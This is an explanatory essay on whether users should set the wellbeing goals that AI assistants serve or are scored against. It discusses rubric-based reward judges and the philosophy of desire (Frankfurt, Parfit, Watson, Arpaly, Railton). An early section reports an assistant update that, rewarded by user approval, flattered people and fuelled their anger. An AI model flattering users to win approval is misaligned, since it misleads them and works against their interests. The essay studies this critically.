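# Letting users set their own wellbeing goals for AI assistants

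## What it means for users to set an assistant's wellbeing goal

People bring AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude their work and homework, and increasingly their quarrels, habits and hard decisions. Developers and researchers have therefore begun to test whether a conversation leaves the person better off, which requires a definition of "better off". One way to define it is a *self-set goal*, in which the user states what counts as a benefit for them and the assistant has to serve that goal or be graded against it.

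A *momentary wish* is whatever the user asks for or prefers right now, and it usually agrees with their wellbeing goal. When someone who wants to learn Spanish asks for a verb table, providing it serves both. The two conflict when someone who has said they want to give up a habit asks the assistant to help them indulge it.

### How a score shapes an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write responses. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the *reward*. The developer then updates the model to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts toward whatever tends to be rewarded.

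Much of that reward has come from human ratings. Raters compare two responses and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model to predict their picks. These ratings measure whether a response pleased someone at the time, not whether it did them good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The small group who tried it before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

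A *judge model*, meaning a language model that reads a conversation and scores it, can apply a more considered standard, provided somebody writes the standard down. For a sum in arithmetic a program can simply compare the answer with the right one. Benefit to a user has no answer key, so the judge needs a *benefit rubric*, a written list of criteria for how much good a conversation did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form. Each criterion has a weight *w*, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge returns *g* = 1 if the criterion holds and *g* = 0 if it does not. In the simplest version the reward is the weighted sum:

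*r* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

A rubric for conversations about a quarrel might give 3 points if the reply asks about the other person's side, 2 points if it suggests something the user could do, and −4 if it endorses an accusation without evidence. A reply that asks about the other side but endorses such an accusation would score −1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this method to medicine and science, using a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. Nobody has a reference answer for whether a conversation about a failing marriage helped. A written rubric also doesn't fully determine the score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone made the scores vary substantially.

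Researchers are nevertheless scoring benefit at scale. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations and used a judge model to score them on 809 criteria. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the judge model. That is decent agreement about whether a behaviour occurred, but it cannot show that the behaviour makes anyone's life better, because the users were simulated.

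### Who writes the rubric

At present, the developer usually sets the wellbeing goal, with help from hired experts. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped the company build rubrics for complex conversations. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a council of outside experts will help the company "define and measure well-being", while OpenAI stays accountable for the choices. Experts know things that users don't, and outsiders can inspect and criticise a single published standard.

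The weakness of a single wellbeing standard is that it has to fit everybody, and the results depend heavily on whose standard it is. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced a benchmark that grades models on seven dimensions of a good life, including health, relationships, finances and faith. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) compared a pluralistic version of that benchmark with a Christian one, keeping the questions and scoring structure but changing the criteria and the judges' instructions. Twenty models scored about 17 points lower out of 100 on the Christian version, and 31 points lower on faith. The paper interprets this as a fault in the models. Readers who don't share its theology can still accept the narrower point that rewriting the rubric changed the scores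 substantially.

The system could also set the goal itself, by inferring what benefits a person from what they do. Economists have long used a similar method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, they found pleasure and pain hard to measure, so they came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences and to infer those preferences from people's choices. OpenAI says in a post that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows the product is useful. Inference takes no effort from users and can pick up things they would never think to write down. But a person may come back every night to something they wish they could leave alone, and a record of their visits wouldn't show that. The same OpenAI post says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

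The remaining candidate for setting the goal is the user. Some evidence suggests that people differ enough to make this worthwhile. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, came from English-speaking online workers, and concerned an assistant's conduct rather than the respondent's own good. They are better evidence against a single standard than for any particular way of collecting personal standards.

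These forms of authorship can mix. In any case, a user's goal would apply within the rules that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Some of those rules would be *protective limits*, which users cannot switch off by setting their own goals.

### Saved instructions and training rewards

One way a user's own wellbeing goal can take effect is at run time, while the assistant is in use. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that custom instructions apply to every new conversation until the user changes them, and that a memory feature keeps details the user asks it to keep. Someone could already write there that they are trying to drink less and want no wine pairings with their recipes. The model itself doesn't change, but it receives this text along with each request. Choosing a "friendly" or "candid" personality doesn't set a wellbeing goal, because, as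 OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* notes, that setting guides only how ChatGPT communicates.

Developers can also use the user's goal in training. A judge model reads the conversation together with the goal, and the reward depends on how well the assistant served that goal. One model can learn from many conversations, each scored against that user's goal, so developers don't need to build a separate model for each person. They can also use the scores only to test a model, not to train it.

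A user can delete a saved instruction in seconds without affecting anyone else, whereas a training reward changes the model for everyone who uses it. But an instruction has to work against whatever habits the model learned in training. Fidji Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, written for OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1, conceded that custom instructions had not always worked as they should and that a user-defined personality could drift during a conversation. The new model was meant to follow custom instructions more reliably.

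### Which theory of wellbeing a self-set goal assumes

Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists equate wellbeing with getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

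A self-set goal seems to fit desire theory, which ties a person's wellbeing to getting what they want. The simplest version, on which a person is better off whenever a current desire is satisfied, cannot support such a goal because it would give every momentary wish as much weight. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime also fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Parfit's case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. A life on the drug would count as very good because it satisfies a strong desire every day. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and a self-set goal usually states a desire of that kind. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) proposes a more permissive condition, that satisfying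 a desire adds to a person's wellbeing if the person could explain what they see in its object.

People can support letting users set goals without accepting a desire theory. In *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, Clark separates two questions that people tend to confuse, who knows what is good for a person and who has the authority to act on it. He points out that he has the authority to manage his own pension, though he knows far less about pensions than a financial adviser does. A hedonist or an objective list theorist could leave the goal to the user on similar grounds, or because people often know and care more about their own lives than others do.

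So, strictly speaking, a self-set goal presupposes none of the three theories, but the theory affects how the goal can be mistaken. If wellbeing is the fulfilment of a person's larger desires, then reaching the goal is itself part of being better off, and the goal is mistaken mainly when the person lacked information or misread their own wants. On the other two views, the goal is only evidence of what would benefit the user, and an assistant could serve it faithfully while leaving them worse off.

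### An opt-in wellbeing mode

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a *concierge* carries out requests, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with the user, and a *coach* challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should give a brief reason based on the user's stated goals or the evidence. The paper's main answer to the charge of paternalism is that users may overrule the assistant, change the goal or switch modes at any time.

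They also want the mode to influence training. If the underlying model has learned to seek quick approval, they argue, buttons and menus added on top will keep conflicting with what it has learned. They sketch three kinds of training signal, in order of increasing cost. The first scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate ambiguity. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what followed, such as how much regret people later reported.

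Users control only part of this. They pick the role and can change the goal, but the outcome measures Anderson and colleagues suggest include standard scales. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, a psychologist's list that resembles an objective list theory. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their own lives, but it gives everyone the same statements. A user who wants above all to finish a thesis, and accepts a miserable year to do it, might succeed and score worse on both. Anderson and colleagues also mention measuring progress toward goals and outcomes specific to the behaviour in question, which are closer to the user's own standard. They would let the weights among training targets vary with the context and the chosen role, which leaves open what should happen when a person's goal and a standard scale conflict.

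In their worked example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is harmless, and a rater who saw only that reply would probably approve. But over weeks, the replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation.

In a version of the case with a self-set goal, the user has noticed the habit, dislikes it, and has saved an instruction asking the assistant to help them stop checking what messages mean. At midnight a two-word text arrives and they ask anyway. If the assistant offers a comforting guess about what the text means, a thumbs-up would reward it, and a system that infers benefit from return visits would count the nightly questions as success. A developer's general rubric might reward or penalize the guess, depending on how much weight it gives to warmth. Only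 a rubric built from the user's own statement would clearly penalize it. But the user can also override the assistant, and if they do so every night, the goal achieves very little. If they can't, the assistant is enforcing an old instruction against the user's current request.

This case is relatively mild. Hardly anyone would call the goal harmful, a lapse means losing some sleep, and the person asking at midnight is in much the same state of mind as when they wrote the instruction. With an eating disorder, the goal itself can be harmful. Someone may ask for help to eat less, mean it, and defend it after thought, and the assistant would harm them by helping. With addiction, the goal is more often sound, and the difficulty is whether the user should be able to override it, because a person who wants to stop gambling may want the assistant to resist them on the night they want to bet. In a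 crisis, such as a suicidal one, both a person's goals and their capacity to make decisions can change within hours, so an instruction saved last month may be a poor guide to what they need tonight.

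## Second-order desires and the case for self-set goals

Someone who asks an assistant at midnight what a two-word text means wants reassurance, and may also want to stop wanting it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how a person can have such conflicting desires. His account suggests why a self-set goal might deserve more weight than a momentary wish, but his subject was free will, and applying the account to wellbeing takes some further argument.

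### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from *first-order desires*, which are desires to do or not do something, such as placing a bet or going for a run. He uses "want" loosely, so people can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing it, or while wanting something else more. Knowing someone's first-order desires therefore isn't enough to determine what they will do. Frankfurt reserves *will* for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted.

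A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics and thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, so giving it to him wouldn't satisfy any desire he now has. He might even sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't take it.

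When people want to have a particular first-order desire, they usually also want it to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls this further want a *second-order volition*. His example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If that desire does move him, he has the will he wants. If he wanders off to do something else, he doesn't, even though he wanted to work the whole time. Frankfurt adds that the man can't coherently want his desire to work to prevail unless he already has it, whereas the physician can want a craving he doesn't have.

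The distinction affects how an assistant can help with the goals users might write. "Help me work in the mornings instead of scrolling" expresses a second-order volition, so the assistant can support a desire the user already has. "Make me someone who likes exercise", from a person with no wish to exercise, expresses only a second-order desire, so the assistant has no existing desire to exercise to support yet. Many other goals state first-order desires, such as wanting to finish a thesis, though the person probably also wants that desire to win out over the desire to watch television.

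### The unwilling addict, the wanton and the willing addict

To show what a second-order volition adds, Frankfurt describes drug addicts who share the same physical condition and give in to every craving. (Real addiction is rarely so absolute.) The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own. Frankfurt thinks this is why the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug, even though the craving is also his.

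A *wanton* has no second-order volitions. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires about taking the drug, and he may plan carefully how to get it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on, so neither outcome is a defeat for him. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons and thinks that adults sometimes act wantonly.

The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's account his will isn't free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted to be moved by the craving. Yet he takes it freely, and may be morally responsible for doing so, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

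The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton could all take the drug at the same times. Asked for a wellbeing goal, the unwilling addict would want help stopping and the willing addict would want help carrying on, while the wanton could offer only his next request. A developer who infers goals from behaviour could easily confuse the three. This is a reason to ask people, because what they say about their desires can carry information that their behaviour doesn't.

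Frankfurt explains when an action expresses a person's own will, but he doesn't argue that such an action is good for the person. In a footnote he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. The willing addict has the will he wants and may still be ruining his health. Frankfurt does think free will is worth having, since a person who lacks it can feel estranged from himself, a bystander to his own conduct. The unwilling addict is worse off for this. But Frankfurt also writes that a person with all the freedom there is may lack other good things in life. We therefore need a further premise to conclude that what a person wants to want would do her good.

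### The argument in steps

With that premise added, the case for self-set goals runs as follows:

1. People do better when the desires they want to act on prevail over the others.
2. They know better than anyone else which desires those are.
3. A goal that they state calmly expresses those desires.
4. So an assistant that is meant to benefit them should be judged by how well it serves that goal.

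The first premise connects will to wellbeing, and it has some initial support. Bruckner accepts a resonance condition, on which nothing is good for a person if they don't care about it at all. An assistant that steered people toward such ends would fail that condition. But a craving also resonates, often more strongly than the wish to be free of it, so resonance alone gives no reason to favour the desires a person wants to act on.

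### Parfit's drug

Parfit (1984) offers such a reason in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He argues against the *summative* theory, which adds up a lifetime's satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones, weighting each by its strength.

His counterexample is the previously described addictive drug with a free lifelong supply. Each morning's injection satisfies the craving at once, without causing pleasure or pain, and the rest of the day goes on as before.

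Parfit gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. If the morning desire counts for 10 and the person's standing dislike of being addicted counts for −3 a day, each day on the drug adds 7 points of wellbeing. Over 40 years, or 14,600 days, that comes to 102,200 points. The total would stay positive unless the dislike outweighed the craving, and Parfit thinks it probably wouldn't.

Parfit thinks this implausible gain comes from adding up satisfied desires. He prefers a *global* theory, which counts only preferences about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The person would rather not become addicted, and once addicted would rather stop. They took the morning desires into account when forming these preferences, so the theory doesn't count those desires again.

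A company that treats every satisfied request as a benefit is adding up satisfied desires, much as a summative theory of wellbeing does. If someone gets a comforting answer every night but has a standing wish to stop asking, this method counts many satisfied desires against that one wish. Their self-set goal records what they would prefer about the nights taken together.

One shortcut that looks closer to Frankfurt is to keep adding up desires but leave out any the person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this. On his view, to be in pain is partly to want the experience to stop. People in agony would also rather not have that desire, so the shortcut would leave it out and imply that agony isn't bad for them. A benefit rubric could contain the same mistake. A user who asks for help to stop dwelling on their back pain still has a good reason to get it treated, and a judge model shouldn't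 ignore the pain just because the user wishes they didn't mind it.

Chris Heathwood, who defends summative theories, doubts that the drug case works in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. He finds the idea of a global desire unclear, since a person can also consider each morning's injection as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible, because the addict strongly wants the injection, knows it is happening and goes on wanting it while it happens, yet supposedly gets no pleasure from it. If the injection is pleasant after all, the "addiction" looks much like a harmless craving for morning coffee. Heathwood compares the wish to be free of it to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. He thinks it would be best to lose the aversion, but that a person who can't should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration.

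This reply is strongest against goals that rest only on distaste for a habit. When someone loses sleep, money or a friendship to a habit, those losses frustrate their other desires, so the habit may leave them worse off even if all their desires are simply added up. The claim that people do better when the desires they want to act on prevail is therefore fairly secure for a user who wants to stop asking for help decoding texts because it keeps them awake, but less secure for one who is merely ashamed of asking.

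### What gives a higher-order desire authority

Gary Watson raised a more basic worry about the hierarchy in *Free Agency* (1975). Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. Suppose a man wants to bet, wants to save his money, and wants his desire to save to prevail. Why should that last desire decide the matter? He might not care whether it wins, which would make him a wanton one level up. If he does care because of a third-order desire, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end.

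Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He argued in 1971 that a person can end it by committing decisively to a first-order desire. The commitment "resounds" through every higher level and leaves no further question to ask. Watson called this arbitrary, because refusing to go to a higher level doesn't explain why the level where the person stopped is special.

Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), using a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum can stop without being arbitrary if they are confident that more checking would give the same answer. Likewise, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind. Such a person identifies with the desire *wholeheartedly*. They may still feel the desire they rejected, but they are no longer divided about which one to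 side with. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992) he added that a wholehearted person is satisfied with their will, meaning that they have no inclination to change it. Because this satisfaction isn't another desire, it needs no higher desire to support it.

These replies answer the regress objection better than the objection about authority. Checking a sum is worthwhile because the sum has a right answer, but it is much less clear what would make a commitment right. A person can also be wholehearted about something that harms them, as the willing addict seems to be.

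Watson's own solution was to drop the hierarchy and distinguish valuing from desiring. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say make up a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Once they have judged that saving the money is worth more than the bet, they naturally want that judgment to determine what they do. This second-order volition follows from the judgment and gets its authority from it.

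On Watson's account, it matters what users think is worthwhile about the goals they set. By contrast, Frankfurt's hierarchy offers no ground for discounting a goal written on a whim, such as becoming a person who gets up at four, because a capricious second-order volition is still a second-order volition. If the user instead writes "I want to get up at four because it's the only quiet time I have to write", the reason helps an assistant decide how to respond when the user is exhausted or finds a quiet hour in the evening.

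### When the considered judgment is worse than the impulse

For both philosophers, what is most a person's own is something like a considered stand, whether a commitment or a judgment of value. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that the impulse can be the better guide. Her best-known case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Having absorbed the morality of the slaveholding South, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways give him the chance, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames his own weakness.

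Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than he would if his soft heart had just happened to push him the right way. Through weeks of talking with Jim about his hopes and fears, Huck has come to see that Jim is a person like himself, and he responds to that fact without consciously forming a judgment about it. So he acts for a better reason than the one that guided his deliberation. An assistant graded on Huck's calmly stated goal, to do his duty and give Jim up, would have been rewarded for strengthening his resolve.

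Huck's mistake concerns what he owes someone else, so another of Arpaly's cases is a more direct counterexample to a claim about a person's own good. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but during the programme she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. She feels this way because the research doesn't use her best talents and the people who thrive there are quite unlike her. She still judges that she ought to stay. If she quits because of these feelings, she will think she has given in, but Arpaly argues that quitting may be more rational than staying.

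Suppose Emily had told an assistant that her goal was to finish her doctorate and asked it to keep her on track, but each evening she wanted to talk about anything except chemistry. A rubric based on her goal would count those evenings as lapses, even though they are the best available evidence that the goal is wrong.

Arpaly's examples are convincing partly because she stipulates what the impulse is responding to, which an assistant can't know for certain. From a single conversation, Emily's reluctance might look just like that of a student who would love the work once past a dull month. The examples are a reason not to count every departure from a self-set goal as a failure, though they don't justify siding with impulses in general. If a user keeps departing from a goal, a sensible assistant would ask about it.

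### Whether there is a settled preference to know

The argument's second premise, that people know best which desires they want to act on, assumes that there is something definite to know. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a similar assumption made by behavioural economists.

Infante and colleagues criticize a method for deciding what benefits people whose choices are inconsistent. The economist treats the inconsistencies as mistakes and measures a person's welfare by what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The method supports the "nudges" of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues say it relies on a picture of a human being as an inner rational agent trapped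 inside a faulty psychological shell, with consistent preferences that should appear once the faults are corrected.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Today's hunger seems a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but the finding doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

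Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would settle what a person prefers by imagining SuperReasoner, who is exactly like an ordinary man named Joe except that he has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but that knowledge might not determine which is worth more to him overall. If it doesn't, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making an error of reasoning, and there is no underlying preference for an economist to recover.

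*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of the method, proposes that corrected preferences make sense without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another, instead of a hidden process of perfect reasoning. This answers the charge of bad psychology but helps less with SuperReasoner, since a preference for cake and a preference for fruit could each be consistent with everything else Joe wants.

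A self-set goal avoids part of this problem because the user states it, so nobody has to reconstruct it. But, as in the snack experiment, a person might write one goal about food after lunch and a different one at five o'clock, and it isn't obvious which should govern the assistant. Infante and colleagues describe a cautious rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that could be adapted here. Bernheim and Rangel would follow a person's choice between two options when it stays the same across irrelevant changes in circumstances, and accept that the rest is ambiguous. By that standard, a goal that someone has repeated for months, in different moods, deserves a good deal of deference. If a goal changes with the time of day, it deserves little, and the assistant might reasonably just do what the user asks.

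The doubt about a consistent inner self is also weaker in some cases. Infante and colleagues allow that modelling the mind as two competing systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. They are more sceptical when economists extend this model to everyday inconsistencies. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is therefore a better candidate for a self-set goal than Joe in the cafeteria.

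Where a user does have a preference, the premise requires only that they know it better than whoever else would set the goal. Frankfurt himself held that people can be unaware of their second-order desires, or deceive themselves about them, as much as their first-order ones. Someone who is often wrong about what they want may still be a better judge of it than a developer who has never met them or a program that has only their click data. The user's advantage is less clear over a spouse or a therapist of ten years, but spouses and therapists seldom write the rubric for an assistant.

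### What a calm statement expresses

The third premise connects the person's desires to the words they type. Watson gives the best reason for caring whether the person was calm when they wrote them. He observes that some desires change what a person is inclined to judge, but only while they last. Before and after, the person thinks the desire isn't worth acting on. When calm, they are likely to regret having been swayed and to want to guard against it. One example is a gambler who is certain at midnight that tonight is different but never believes it at breakfast. If his statements conflict, the one he makes at breakfast is more likely to express what he values.

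A goal written calmly may still not express the person's own values. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wicked may still feel real guilt about leaving their marriage, and describe the feeling in moral language, while seeing no justification for staying. They could calmly write "help me stop thinking about leaving". Watson would say that this reports a habit of feeling, not a judgment about how to live. He also concedes that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with an articulate conception of the good life. Many would presumably improvise if asked to state one in a text box.

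Frankfurt also argues that someone with unresolved conflicts among their second-order desires may have no second-order volition at all. A person who half wants to stop drinking and half wants to stop feeling bad about it can type either goal. A judge model will treat whichever they choose as a settled commitment, because nothing in the sentence shows that they almost chose the other.

*The Model and the Tree*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists working on AI and human flourishing, argues that telling a system what one wants to want "isn't enough". A user might say that they would like to be interested in arthouse cinema, and the system would fill their feed with it. This might change what they watch without changing them, since a taste in films has little to do with the kind of life they are trying to lead. Drawing on Aristotle and John Stuart Mill, the essay holds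 that flourishing is something people do, so nobody else can deliver it to them. An assistant should therefore help people think about who they want to become and point out tensions among their commitments. The film example is a problem even if one doesn't accept the whole theory, because the user named something easy to supply and the system did no more than supply it.

A self-set goal is therefore better evidence of what would benefit a user when the user has explained what it is for and has had a chance to notice what it conflicts with. Both take more effort than filling in a settings page, and the assistant will have weaker evidence about users who won't make that effort.

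### From the goal to a standard for the assistant

Even if the premises hold for a particular user, the conclusion concerns only that user's good. If their goal would harm someone else, as Huck's would have harmed Jim, the argument gives an assistant no reason to serve it. The argument also doesn't imply that the assistant should refuse every momentary wish that conflicts with the goal. A rubric can reward the assistant for mentioning the goal once and then answering the question, or for asking whether the goal has changed. How hard the assistant should resist is a separate matter, because people can want help with a goal without wanting anyone to enforce it.

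The premises support a presumption in favor of a self-set goal. Bruckner takes a similar view of desires in general: wanting something creates a presumption that it is good for the person, which other facts can defeat. The presumption for a self-set goal is stronger when the person has held the goal steadily, can say what they see in it, and is losing something they care about to the desire it opposes. The user who keeps losing sleep over text messages meets all three conditions. Emily meets the first two, but her goal is still a mistake.

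She might discover this by learning what the next four years would involve, or by talking to people who left. So her case suggests a stricter standard than a calm statement, namely whether she would still approve of the goal after considering it properly. Some philosophers go further and ask what an *ideal advisor*, a fully informed version of the person, would want the actual person to want.

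## Reflective endorsement as the test of a goal

The stricter standard that Emily's case suggested is *reflective endorsement*, the approval a person gives, or would give, to something after considering it properly. That usually means having the relevant facts, enough time, and nobody pressing for a particular answer. People can reflectively endorse a goal, a habit, a single conversation or a whole year of their lives.

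The user who asks at midnight what a two-word text means illustrates how reflective endorsement differs from consent, satisfaction and second-order desire. They *consented* to the assistant's memory feature when they switched it on, but people consent to many things they wouldn't approve of, such as terms of service they haven't read. They are *satisfied* if a comforting guess pleases them. They have a *second-order desire* to stop craving reassurance, but Frankfurt allowed that people can form such desires on a whim. Reflective endorsement would come later, if at all, when they read back through a month of these exchanges and consider whether they are glad the assistant answered as it did. They might conclude that the reassurance got them through a bad month and that their goal had been too strict.

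### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

In that example the endorsement is *actual*, because the person reflects and then approves. Endorsement is *hypothetical* when someone else, or a program, predicts that the person would approve after reflecting. An assistant mostly has to work with predictions, because it answers in seconds and few people want to examine their deeper commitments before getting help with something as simple as a verb table.

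Predictions about what users would endorse on reflection are easy to abuse. A developer who thinks people spend too much time online can claim that users would agree if they thought about it. Some predictions can be tested. If an assistant expects a user to regret an email by morning, someone can ask the user then. But nobody can test a claim about what the user would think if they knew everything. Murphy (1999) compares doubts about such claims with older doubts about John Rawls's theory of justice, which appeals to an agreement that people would make in an imaginary situation. Critics asked why people should be bound by an agreement they never actually made.

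Actual endorsement can be an unreliable test because asking for it can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, though the two figures were equivalent. A user asked "Are you glad the assistant challenged you?" may likewise approve of something they would have condemned if asked "Did it nag you?"

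Whether a user endorses a goal also depends on when they are asked. A student who asks an assistant to hold them to a demanding thesis schedule might approve of it in September, resent it in February and be grateful for it in June. In September they don't yet know what the schedule is like. In February they know, but they are exhausted. By June they also know how things turned out, so June can look like the best time to ask.

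But the months of work have also changed the person answering. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people who have made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing projects because of what they have already invested. So some approval afterward is likely whether or not the assistant helped.

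*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosophical paper, argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. On this view, an earlier self's disapproval doesn't make a life worse for the later self who enjoys it. The view also seems to imply that a life with very little is good for someone who has learned to be content with it, which many people would question.

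### The fully informed advisor

Ideal-advisor theories avoid choosing among these imperfect moments by imagining the person reflecting without their usual limitations. Loeb (1995) describes a related early proposal by Richard Brandt that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. The best-known ideal-advisor theory is in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986).

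Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, has unlimited powers of imagination, and makes no errors in working out how to achieve his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. He asks this rather than what A+ wants for himself because the two can differ. For instance, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

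His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick but also dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows how much Lonnie will dislike drinking clear fluids instead, but would still want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

In Railton's account, the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him, not the advice of the imaginary Lonnie-Plus. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice. An assistant that tries to predict what a user would endorse can't find out that Lonnie is dehydrated by imagining Lonnie-Plus. If it already knows, it can tell Lonnie and let him reflect for himself.

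Railton accepts some awkward results. A+ might find several options equally good, in which case the person has more than one good. Some people might have an interest in things that others find repulsive, and Railton would rather call those things immoral or ugly than insist that they could never benefit anyone. He defines a person's good relative to a time, and sets aside the problems that arise when interests change.

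Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, an advisor must know what each is like from the inside, and a written report won't convey that. But some lives depend on ignorance. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. An advisor who knows all the alternatives can't also experience life as that person does.

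A defender could have the advisor live each life in turn, forgetting the others each time, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubts that this would produce a single verdict, because the advisor would have valued different things in different lives and it isn't clear which of those outlooks the advisor should use to compare them. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel writes that the limitations removed by idealization "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". He adds that an advisor used to perfect knowledge might see our ordinary condition much as we would see severe brain damage, and might think us better off dead.

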